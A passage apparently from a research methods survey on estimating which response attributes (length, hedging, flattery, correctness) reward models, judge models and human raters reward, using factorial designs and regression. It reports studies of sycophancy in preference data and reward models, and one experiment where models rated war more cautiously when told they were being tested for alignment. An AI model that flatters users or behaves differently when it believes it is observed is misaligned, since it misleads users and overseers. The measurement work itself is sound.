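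These parts still don't fully separate the attributes, because the hedge and the compliment also add length. The extra sentence has 17 words, the hedge six and the compliment five. If the 17 words raised the score by 0.4 points and every word counted equally, the hedge would add 0.14 points through its length alone. The researcher could cut six words elsewhere, at the risk of removing content, or make the long version much longer. If it took 100 extra words to add 0.4 points, six words would add only 0.02. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a similar precaution, a length budget for each message, which reduced the length differences between styled and neutral responses but did not rule out every effect of length.

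Assembled responses can sound stilted, and if all two hundred prompts use the same compliment, the experiment measures the effect of that compliment, not flattery in general. A language model can write more natural versions from instructions, but it may change the tone or the amount of detail along with the hedge. Some experiments rewrite both members of a pair so that any traces of rewriting cancel. A simpler compromise is to write ten hedges and ten compliments by hand and assign them to prompts at random.

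The researcher then has to check that each version has the intended attributes. Word counts catch many failures. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, reports that the chosen responses in its medical training set averaged 221 tokens (the word pieces that language models process) and 5.76 hedging words, close to the rejected responses' 235 tokens and 5.85 hedging words. The control set was less balanced, and its chosen responses were longer and more hedged. After training on the control set, the rank correlation between the reward model's preferences and differences in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

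Counting words doesn't show whether "may" expresses doubt or gives permission, so a judge model or a human reader has to decide. In the style-features study, a judge model read two responses in random order and picked the one with more of the feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a broader check, in which two judge models scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the target property and left the rest alone. One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, so a second judge was useful. For correctness, an answer key is safer than a judge model or a human reader.

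If a version fails, the researcher should rewrite it or drop the whole prompt. Deleting only the failed versions can bring back the correlations between attributes that the design removed. For example, a language model might often fail to hedge correct answers when instructed to. Deleting those versions would leave hedging more common among the wrong answers.

### Fitting the scores

Suppose the reward model's scores follow this formula, which is invented for illustration:

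r = 2C + 0.4L + 0.2H + 0.6F − 1.0CH − 0.8CF.

The product CH equals 1 only if a response is both correct and hedged, so a hedge adds 0.2 points to a wrong answer and takes 0.8 from a correct one. CF works in the same way for flattery. The sixteen scores are:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Correct, short | Correct, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Hedged | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
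| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Hedged and flattering | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Correctness adds 2 points to the score of a plain response but only 0.2 to the score of one with a hedge and a compliment. When both are present, a long wrong answer outscores a short correct one, 1.2 to 1.0.

The researcher, who doesn't know the formula, fits a regression to the scores. Each prompt gets its own intercept, because some prompts produce higher scores whatever the response. With a full factorial design, each estimate is just the difference between two averages. The eight flattering versions average 1.25 and the other eight average 1.05, so the average effect of flattery is 0.2. The same calculation gives 1.1 for correctness, 0.4 for length and −0.3 for hedging.

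If the regression includes interactions, the coefficient on flattery (F) depends on how the researcher codes the levels. Coding them as 0 and 1 gives 0.6, the effect of flattery when the answer is wrong. Coding them as −½ and +½ gives 0.2, the average effect across correct and wrong answers. Both numbers are right, but reading the 0.6 as an average effect would overstate the average threefold.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used nearly the same design and estimator. Twenty language models rated from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war in scenarios that combined high and low levels of five attributes: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, with and without an added sentence stating that it was being tested for alignment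 with human values. Chupilkin fitted the ratings by ordinary least squares and noted that, in a balanced full factorial, each coefficient is the attribute's AMCE. Repeating the ratings made sense because a language model's answers, unlike a reward model's scores, can vary from run to run.

Chupilkin clustered the pooled standard errors by model, but for a single reward model the researcher should cluster by prompt. Suppose there are 200 prompts and the effect of flattery varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the average effect is 0.5 / √200 = 0.035, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.27. If nothing else varied, a regression that treated the 3,200 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.009, a quarter of the correct one.

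Interactions take more data to estimate precisely than average effects. With the same random variation in each score, an interaction's standard error is twice that of an average effect, because the interaction is a difference between two differences, each using half of the versions. When Baig and colleagues simulated their hotel experiment in advance, they expected to reliably detect average effects of about 2 percentage points, but the planned interaction between guest rating and number of reviews only if it exceeded 5 points.

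For the same reason, a nonsignificant interaction is weak evidence that two attributes don't interact. In their study of job seekers, Wang and colleagues decided beforehand that a change of less than 0.05 in choice probability was negligible. They then tested the value people put on an appeal and found that it changed by less than this as the hiring system's error rate rose from 10% to 30%. To claim that length and correctness don't interact, a researcher could set a limit of, say, 0.1 reward points and check that the interaction's 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

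### The average depends on the mix of responses

In the invented formula, flattery adds 0.6 points to a wrong answer and takes 0.2 from a correct one. The design makes half the answers correct, which gives the average of +0.2. A language model that answers 90% of questions correctly has a different average:

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.12.

| Attribute | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on correct answers | Average, 50% correct | Average, 90% correct |
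|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Hedged | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Flattering | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.12 |

The average effect of flattery changes sign when 75% of the responses are correct, so two researchers using different mixes of correct and incorrect responses could disagree about whether the same reward model favors flattery, without either making a mistake. A researcher therefore has to say which mix an average effect refers to. Bansak and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of the AMCE, which averages over a distribution of profiles that the researcher specifies in advance.

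With a full factorial, the researcher can reweight the sixteen average scores afterwards without scoring more responses. The weights could be how often a language model produces each combination of attributes, which would account for correlations between them, such as a tendency to hedge more when it is wrong. If that language model improves, the researcher can update the weights and recompute the average.

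An average effect can also be positive when most individual effects are negative. Bansak and colleagues give an example with three types of voter. One type ranks every candidate with a certain attribute above every candidate without it. The other two types slightly prefer candidates without the attribute when everything else is equal. If the three types are equally common and all profiles are equally likely, the attribute's AMCE is about +8 percentage points, although two thirds of the voters prefer candidates without it.

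A large majority can also prefer an attribute whose AMCE is close to zero. Bansak and colleagues give the example of right-handed voters who prefer right-handed candidates but care far more about almost everything else. They conclude that a typical conjoint survey can't estimate the share of voters who prefer an attribute, because each person makes too few choices. With a reward model, the researcher can score a response to each prompt with and without flattery and count how often flattery raises the score.

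### Combinations that rarely occur

Some of the sixteen versions are odd. Hardly any language model would write "I'm not certain, but I think nitrogen makes up most of Earth's atmosphere", and the reward model's training data may have included few such responses. Its scores for them may be a less reliable guide to how it scores ordinary text, but the design gives them the same weight as common combinations.

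If the researcher drops the four odd versions, which are correct but hedged, hedging varies only among the wrong answers. The estimated effect of hedging then becomes +0.2 instead of −0.3, and the interaction between hedging and correctness can no longer be estimated. It seems better to keep all sixteen versions, report the effects on correct and wrong answers separately, and give the odd versions less weight in any overall average. Choosing hard questions as prompts also helps, because a hedge sounds more natural in answers to them.

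Baig and colleagues checked a related problem in their hotel experiment, where independent randomization sometimes produced a hotel that was better or worse than another in every respect. When they excluded the choice sets with such hotels, the effects of rating and price changed by about 2.4 percentage points, which was small compared with effects of about 30 points.

### Running only half of the versions

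Each extra two-level attribute doubles the number of versions, so ten attributes would need 1,024 per prompt. Scoring them is easy, but writing and checking them takes a lot of work. A fractional factorial design reduces this work by using only a carefully chosen subset. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of language models that manage investment portfolios, uses a half-size design to measure how four retrieved memories affect a decision. It uses the eight combinations with an even number of memories present, rather than all 16.

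For the reward model, this rule keeps the plain wrong short answer, the six versions with exactly two attributes, and the version with all four. Each attribute still appears in half the versions, and each pair appears together in a quarter of them. The average effects are the same as before, with flattery still at +0.2. Strictly, each average effect is now mixed with the interaction of the other three attributes. In *MemTrial*, this mixing added 13–17% to the noise variance on the benchmarks where the researchers had run all 16 combinations.

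Interactions between two attributes are a bigger problem, because the data can't separate the CF interaction from the HL interaction. In these eight versions, C and F are equal (both present or both absent) exactly when H and L are equal. In the example, flattery raises the scores of wrong answers by 0.6 and lowers those of correct ones by 0.2, an interaction of −0.8. In the same eight scores, hedging raises the scores of short responses by 0.1 and lowers those of long ones by 0.7, also an interaction of −0.8. The formula has no HL term, but a researcher with only this half of the versions could conclude that the reward model penalizes hedging in long responses. The data also can't separate CH from LF, or CL from HF.

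One remedy is to use the other eight versions for a randomly chosen half of the prompts. In that half, the apparent HL interaction is +0.8, so the average over both groups is zero, the correct value. The CF interaction is −0.8 in both groups. Each prompt still needs only eight versions, but the researcher cannot calculate every interaction for each prompt. With just four attributes, the full set of sixteen is probably worth the effort.

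### When to use scores and when to use choices

The analysis so far used the reward scores directly. Suppose the researcher instead converted the scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and analyzed the choice probabilities. In the invented formula, length adds 0.4 points whatever the other attributes are. If two answers are otherwise equal, this raises the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the longer answer already leads by 2 points on its other attributes, the same 0.4 points raise its chance only from 88.1% to 91.7%.

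A regression on choice probabilities would therefore find an interaction between length and correctness that the reward doesn't have. The direction of this interaction depends on the competing response. Against a plain, short, wrong response, extra length raises the probability of choosing a plain wrong answer by 9.9 percentage points and a plain correct one by 3.6. Against a plain, short, correct response, the increases are 4.9 points for the wrong answer and 9.9 for the correct one. If the competing response is drawn at random from all sixteen versions, the two increases are nearly equal, at 8.4 and 8.2 points, because wrong answers score below their competitors by about as much as correct answers score above theirs.

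The AMCE of flattery also depends on the rule for turning scores into choices. With random rivals and Bradley–Terry choices, it is 4.3 percentage points. If the higher-scoring response always wins and ties count as half, it is 9.4 points. Neither number is more correct, but best-of-N sampling follows the second rule. A logit regression would remove the false interactions if choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, but it would only recover the scores the researcher already had, with added noise.

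When a reward model supplies scores and we want to know what contributes to them, it makes sense to regress the scores on the response attributes. Choices are useful for predicting win rates or best-of-N selection, and for comparing a reward model with people, who usually provide only choices. They also put reward models with different units on a common scale, though differences in how decisive their choices are will still affect the results.

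A judge model that only names a winner may give the researcher only choices to analyze, but if it answers with a single letter and reveals its token probabilities, the researcher can use the log-odds of A over B as a score. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) follows this approach, using probabilities to describe a choice and log-odds to attribute the choice to its causes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain that this works because a language model's logits, the scores it gives each possible token, correspond to the utilities that economists normally have to infer from choices. Sampling from the logits is mathematically the same as adding Gumbel noise to them and picking the highest total, with the sampling temperature setting the amount of noise. For models with hidden logits, Buchanan and Foster estimated the same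 quantities from repeated choices.

Numerical ratings from a judge model can create false interactions, just as probabilities do, because the scale has ends. In Chupilkin's experiment, the sentence about alignment testing reduced the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. For one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 26.8 to 0.06, so no attribute could lower it much further. Chupilkin rescaled each model's ratings to a standard deviation of 1 before comparing attribute effects, but rescaling can't recover differences lost at the bottom of the scale. A standard reward model's scores usually have no such limits.

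### Errors in human choices and errors in the texts

People often contradict themselves in conjoint surveys. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, replicated eight published studies and asked each respondent one question twice, a few moments apart. On average, people gave the same answer only 77% of the time. None of the 9,472 respondents across the researchers' surveys reported noticing the repetition.

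Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a true preference but reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are reversed, so the rate of agreement is 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). Agreement of 77% gives a τ of about 0.13. Reversed answers shrink every AMCE by a factor of 1 − 2τ, here 0.73, so a true effect of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.3. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 2τ corrects this bias, but collecting more answers doesn't. The correction assumes that reversals are unrelated to what people prefer. Clayton and colleagues found little sign that agreement depended on the attributes shown.

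A reward model gives a text the same score every time, so τ is zero and the correction changes nothing. Language models asked to choose between options can be nearly as repeatable. When Baig and colleagues presented 108 choice sets five times each, eight of the eleven models they retested chose the same hotel each time a set was repeated. The other three, all small open-weight models, gave their most common answer 81–93% of the time.

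With a reward model, the errors come from texts that don't match their labels. Some versions labeled as hedged may not express doubt, and some labeled as unhedged may express it. If both mistakes happen at rate q and are unrelated to the other attributes, the estimated effect shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q. With q at 10%, an effect of 0.6 would be estimated as 0.48. The formula is the same as for human choices, but estimating q requires someone to reread a sample of the texts, because scoring them again can't reveal it.

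Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. If every hedge adds six words, no measure of reliability will show that part of the hedging effect is due to length. Two writers can test for this by each writing all sixteen versions independently and comparing the resulting estimates. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the result depends on how each writer worded the hedge.

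### Experiments with language models as choosers

No published study seems to have run a full conjoint design on a reward model using written responses. Two studies look at similar questions without randomizing the attributes. *JudgeProfile* (2026) relates the choices of 19 judge models to 87 attributes of existing responses, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's ratings of AI responses to the responses' features. The closest completed experiments ask language models to choose between options, such as products or policies, whose attributes are randomized. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for nine factors in 10,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars.

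The most useful comparison is with four experiments on shopping and travel. One is the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested choices among real New York hotels. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared rooms within one Hong Kong hotel. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online store with eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

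| Study | Models analyzed | Options per choice | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | 12 | 5 hotels | Linear regression on whether the model chose each hotel |
| Kireyev | 28 | 2 or 3 hotels | Logit on the differences between options |
| Reusens and colleagues | 3 | 2 rooms | Multinomial logit |
| Allouah and colleagues | 3 | 8 products | Conditional logit |

All these models chose between options side by side, so position could influence them. Five of Kireyev's 28 models took the first option 88–100% of the time. Kireyev showed every set in its original order and with the options swapped, which revealed this bias and kept it from distorting the price and quality estimates. Reusens and colleagues excluded several smaller models, partly because they kept picking the first option and partly because their choices implied a preference for higher prices.

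Less extreme position effects were common. In the study by Allouah and colleagues, all three models favored the top row of the page but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to select it, up from 4.5%. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

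A standard reward model can't have position bias, but an experiment on a judge model needs to present each pair in both orders, and probably needs a test like Kireyev's to identify judges whose choices barely depend on the content.

The attributes mostly had sensible effects. In the mock store, an "Overall Pick" label would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower it to 8–9%. Allouah and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the products' quality doesn't explain these differences. Baig and colleagues found that an environmental certificate raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 11.6 percentage points. A line saying that management responds to reviews had an effect of 0.1 points, and an equivalence test ruled out effects larger than 1.5 points.

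The models differed widely around these averages. The effect of the environmental certificate ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points. Being first in the list instead of last added 3.7 points on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. A pooled AMCE depends on the mix of models as much as on the mix of profiles. A conjoint study that averaged over ten reward models could report a modest effect of flattery even if flattery had no effect on nine of them and a very large effect on the tenth.

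Kireyev separated how decisively a model chooses from how it trades price against quality. Choosing more decisively makes all of a model's logit coefficients larger, so Kireyev removed this effect by dividing the coefficient for review score by the one for price, and expressed the result in dollars. At a price of $250 a night, one extra review point (out of ten) was worth $68 to Gemma2 9B and $1,071 to Phi-4 Mini. More capable models tended to choose more decisively, but capability didn't predict how they traded price against quality. Even within one family, the value of a point was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for its Mini version and $500 for Nano. For reward models, this suggests measuring each version separately instead of assuming that a smaller one shares the larger one's preferences.

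The wording of the task also changed the estimates. When Kireyev had Phi-4 Mini reason in writing before answering, the value of a review point fell from $1,020 to $147, although the ranking of the five models tested this way stayed broadly similar. Baig and colleagues saw much smaller changes across nine versions of their prompt, with no attribute's AMCE having a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points. Changing the traveler described in the prompt had a larger effect. The environmental certificate was worth $65 a night for a couple who cared about sustainability and $37 for a family on a budget.

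*Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "context variables" for features that are the same for all the options in a choice. In the reward-model design, these are features of the user's prompt. The effect of a hedge could depend on whether the question is easy, or whether it concerns medicine or history. The researcher can't randomize these features within a prompt, so studying them takes enough prompts of each kind.

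Baig and colleagues also found that a high guest rating helped more when a hotel had many reviews. They suggest that the models treat a rating as more reliable when it comes from more people, which is plausible. But they tested the interaction on choice probabilities, and the average hotel had only a 20% chance of being chosen. In that range, two advantages together raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects, even when their utilities just add. Suppose many reviews add 0.5 to a hotel's utility and a high rating adds 1. Many reviews would raise a 20% chance by 9 percentage points, but if the hotel also had a high rating, they would raise its chance by 12. At least some of the measured interaction could therefore come from the probability scale.

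Chupilkin's experiment shows how much an instruction can change the estimates for a model that takes instructions. Without the sentence about alignment testing, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With the sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 of them. The ranking changed mainly because success and domestic support mattered less, while the change in the effect of civilian victims was too small to distinguish from zero. A judge model's estimates may similarly depend on whether its instructions mention honesty or helpfulness, so the experiment should include the wording of the instructions as an attribute.

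## Regressions on existing responses and preference data

A researcher can use existing responses instead of writing new ones, since millions already have human votes or ratings. The researcher labels some of them for attributes such as length, hedging and flattery, then uses regression to estimate how each attribute relates to the votes or ratings.

For a pair of responses, each label can record which one has more of the attribute: +1 for response A, −1 for response B and 0 if they are equal. The regression is then

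log-odds of choosing A over B = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where the φ's are the labels and the α's are the coefficients. This is the same logit model as in a conjoint analysis, but nobody assigned the levels. Flattering responses may also be longer, or come from better models, so omitted-variable bias is a constant risk.

Coefficients estimated from human choices show how a group of annotators chose among a particular set of responses, and therefore what a reward model could learn from that dataset. To find out what a reward model actually rewards, the researcher has to analyze the model's scores.

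### A formula with 23 attributes

In an early example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 attributes, such as truthfulness, politeness and concision. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression. Its prior treated each attribute as equally likely to help or hurt a response, and large effects as unlikely.

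The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. This is close to the roughly 72% that a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters had reached on the same kind of data, though the 71.3% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way because the held-out set had 1,000 pairs. No single attribute changed the predicted probability of winning by more than about 6 points. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects, and truthfulness also helped.

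GPT-4 labelled agreement with what the user said outright separately from agreement with what the user only implied. The two estimated effects were negatively correlated, a sign that the regression couldn't separate them well, so Sharma and colleagues report only their combined effect. They also refitted the model without a sixth of the data, and separately with one attribute removed at a time. Agreement stayed near the top of the ranking, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. Removing a measured attribute gives an idea of how much the coefficients change when a similar attribute is missing, but it can't rule out a more important attribute that nobody measured.

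These results describe the annotators, but Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model separately. They used the preference model behind Claude 2 to score answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the model usually favored the correction, though on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Much of the 95% may therefore be due to detail and persuasiveness, since the brief correction explained nothing and the agreeing answer was the one that another preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

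### When the user is right

The formula has one coefficient for agreement, whether the user is right or wrong, but a good answer usually agrees with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in three preference datasets. A language model graded each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (an explicit endorsement) and judged whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 responses, its judgments of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

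The researchers then calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The third dataset, Community Alignment, contains choices by people in five countries and was designed to study differences in values.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
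| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in percentage points, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties account for some of the differences between datasets. If we leave them out, the more agreeable response wins 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

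Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these datasets don't show a general preference for flattery, because the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF reasonably well, but in Chatbot Arena the preference for agreement is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, which might make them more receptive to agreement, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

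These gaps are raw percentage differences, not adjusted for length, warmth or other attributes that may accompany agreement. They describe the annotators and the datasets, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on these preferences. A reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement even when users are wrong.

### Flattering models and flattering answers

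When the responses come from different models, an attribute can be associated with winning because the models that have it are better in other ways. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) measures how much this matters. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, had people talk to two anonymous models and choose the better one. A language model scored the conversations for sycophancy (here, mostly unearned praise and agreement) and other attributes. The analysis covered 49,383 votes on 51 models.

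Pooling all the votes, one standard deviation more sycophancy multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33, enough to turn an even contest into a 57% chance. Prolific then added a strength term for each model:

log-odds of i over j = s(i) − s(j) + c·(x(i) − x(j)).

Here s is a model's overall strength, x is the sycophancy of its side of the conversation, and c is the effect of sycophancy. Comparisons can't identify c if every response has its own quality term, but they can with one term per model, because the same model flatters more in some conversations than in others. Adjusting for model strength lowered the odds ratio to 1.12, which gives the more sycophantic side a 53% chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

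The pooled estimate can be larger than the adjusted one only if the more flattering models tended to win more. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this seems backwards, because leaving out model strength would then make flattery look less rewarding than it is.

The adjusted estimate may understate the reward for sycophancy, although Prolific calls it the true size. If a model gains votes by flattering everyone, some of that benefit is included in its strength term, s. The adjusted estimate measures the advantage of a response that flatters more than usual for that model.

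The same analysis found an odds ratio of 1.28 for achieving the user's goal and 0.96 for length, so longer responses did slightly worse. The better-calibrated response, whose confidence better matched what it could support, also lost slightly more often than it won, with an odds ratio of 0.91.

Chatbot Arena's style control uses the same equation, with differences in length and formatting as the x's, but its aim is to rank models by s after removing the effect of style. *RSI Arena* (2026) applies this kind of control to votes on ten models. It reports coefficients for the voters' preferences of 0.29 for list items, 0.22 for bold text and 0.17 for length, with no effect of headings.

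Controlling for style reduced the spread of the models' ratings from 365 points to 208. On the usual Elo scale, a 365-point lead means winning about 89% of contests, and a 208-point lead about 77%. But the correlation between a model's rating and the median length of its answers fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. The models with longer answers may have been better, or the adjustment may have missed part of the voters' preference for length. The adjustment may also remove some real differences in quality, since a list can make an answer easier to use.

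### What people say they value and what they reward

Another way to reduce these problems is to compare one person's ratings of different responses to the same prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* does this with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Each opening prompt went to up to four models. The regression included an intercept for each conversation, a term for each model, and twelve features of the text.

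| Feature, one standard deviation higher | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Caution and caveat phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 |

Length had the largest coefficient, but the median response had only 57 words. The analysis used the logarithm of the word count, so doubling from 50 to 100 words counts as much as doubling from 500 to 1,000. People may want more detail in answers this short but not want today's much longer answers to be even longer. That could explain why Prolific found no advantage for length among newer models, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

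Later in each conversation, participants chose between two responses from the same model. The weights from the first turn predicted these choices only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The length coefficient remained positive but fell to 1.84. On held-out first turns, where the responses came from different models, a similar regression ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Knowing which model wrote a response apparently helped a lot. Model and display position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%.

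Before the conversations, participants had scored how important various qualities were to them. Helpfulness and factuality averaged almost 90 out of 100, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54. The survey didn't ask about length. To compare these priorities with the ratings, the researchers chose a text measure for each quality. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalized words.

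People who said a quality was more important gave its text measure only 0.09 rating points more weight on average (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). This doesn't show that people misjudge their own priorities, because most of the text measures were poor. For example, the density of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a response was. When the researchers instead measured a quality by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response, the average increase was 0.85 points and clearly above zero.

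Longer responses seemed more factual and informative to participants, so someone who wants factual answers may reward length without caring about length itself. The regression can't distinguish the two preferences because it doesn't measure correctness directly. More specific statements were easier to match with behavior. For example, people who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

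Both the stated and the revealed weights describe PRISM's participants. This personal information did little to help predict individual choices. Adding people's comments on other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a more flexible model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

### Regressions on reward scores

Replacing the ratings with a reward model's scores turns the same method into a study of the reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, fitted

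r = α(prompt) + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + e

to the scores of responses in HH-RLHF. Each t is 1 if the response has an attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and the researchers call β the attribute's feature imprint. Since every prompt has two responses and its own intercept, the estimates rely on differences within pairs. If both responses are harmless, the pair gives no direct information about the reward for harmlessness.

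GPT-4 Turbo labeled the responses for 19 attributes. The researchers scored the responses with two related reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, only one of which had been trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without this training and +2.09 in the model with it. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores have no common unit, which could explain the change for eloquence but not the change in the sign of the harmlessness coefficient.

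Both regressions used the same texts and labels, so the changes must come from the reward models. However, the changes may reflect an unlabeled attribute that often accompanies a labeled one, such as a calm tone in harmless responses.

Revel and colleagues also removed any attribute that the others predicted too well, using a cutoff equivalent to an R² of 0.8. This makes the remaining estimates more stable, but it can bias the coefficients on attributes correlated with the removed one.

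Researchers can also build the reward itself from labeled attributes. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 criteria. The experiments used 89 of them. Three open-weight models each scored responses on the criteria and ranked the same responses. A regression found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings, and the weighted sum of the criterion scores became the reward for training.

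In this case, the coefficients show exactly how the reward depends on the criteria. The formula defines the reward, so one extra point on a criterion always changes the reward by that criterion's weight. A feature imprint only approximates a neural network's scores.

The fitted reward included an incentive for sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user rather than compliments. The grader couldn't measure this from one response, because the model might have given the same answer without knowing the user's opinion. It therefore compared the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance had changed. This tests whether the user's opinion influenced the answer, which is closer to what developers worry about than agreement alone.

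Developers can turn the incentive into a penalty before training without knowing where it came from. The regression is less informative about the AI-generated rankings it was fitted to. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored the criteria and ranked the responses, so any mistake it made in both tasks could look like a preference. For example, if it often mistook confidence for accuracy, the weight on accuracy would partly reflect a preference for confidence.

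### Discovering attributes before the regression

A regression can only include attributes that someone thought to label. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extracted attributes from the preference data. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder then described each difference using 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. These features came only from the responses, whereas other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to a reward model's internal activity.

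To name a feature, a language model read five pairs in which it was strong and described what distinguished the responses, such as the use of emojis. Another language model tested the description on 300 further pairs, and the researchers discarded descriptions that didn't match the feature. They then fitted

log-odds of choosing A over B = α + βz + γℓ,

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. To make β easier to interpret, they calculated the change in win rate, which is the average difference in the predicted chance of winning between positive and negative values of z, with length held constant.

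Unlike an average marginal component effect (AMCE), this average comes from features that nobody randomized, and length is the only other attribute held constant. Controlling for length also changes what the regression estimates. If, for example, each example adds fifty words to a response, the regression compares a response that has examples with an equally long one that has other content instead.

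The results for hedging depended on the dataset. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, giving a definitive answer raised it by 8 points. In PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8 points. In Chatbot Arena, refusals had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19.

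Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their method therefore can't estimate how much annotators value correctness compared with style.

In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had little to do with the prompts. Annotators seem to have disliked irrelevant material, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize sustainability even when it is relevant.

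The same approach works for judge models. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied it to the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on about 27,700 pairs. All three models tended to prefer responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and openness to uncertainty.

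Wedgwood and colleagues also found a trade-off between prediction and interpretation. They measured prediction by the chance that the regression ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, where guessing scores 0.5. Features learned without the verdicts scored 0.61 to 0.66, and 18 of the 32 had reliable descriptions. Features from a network trained to predict the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six had reliable descriptions.

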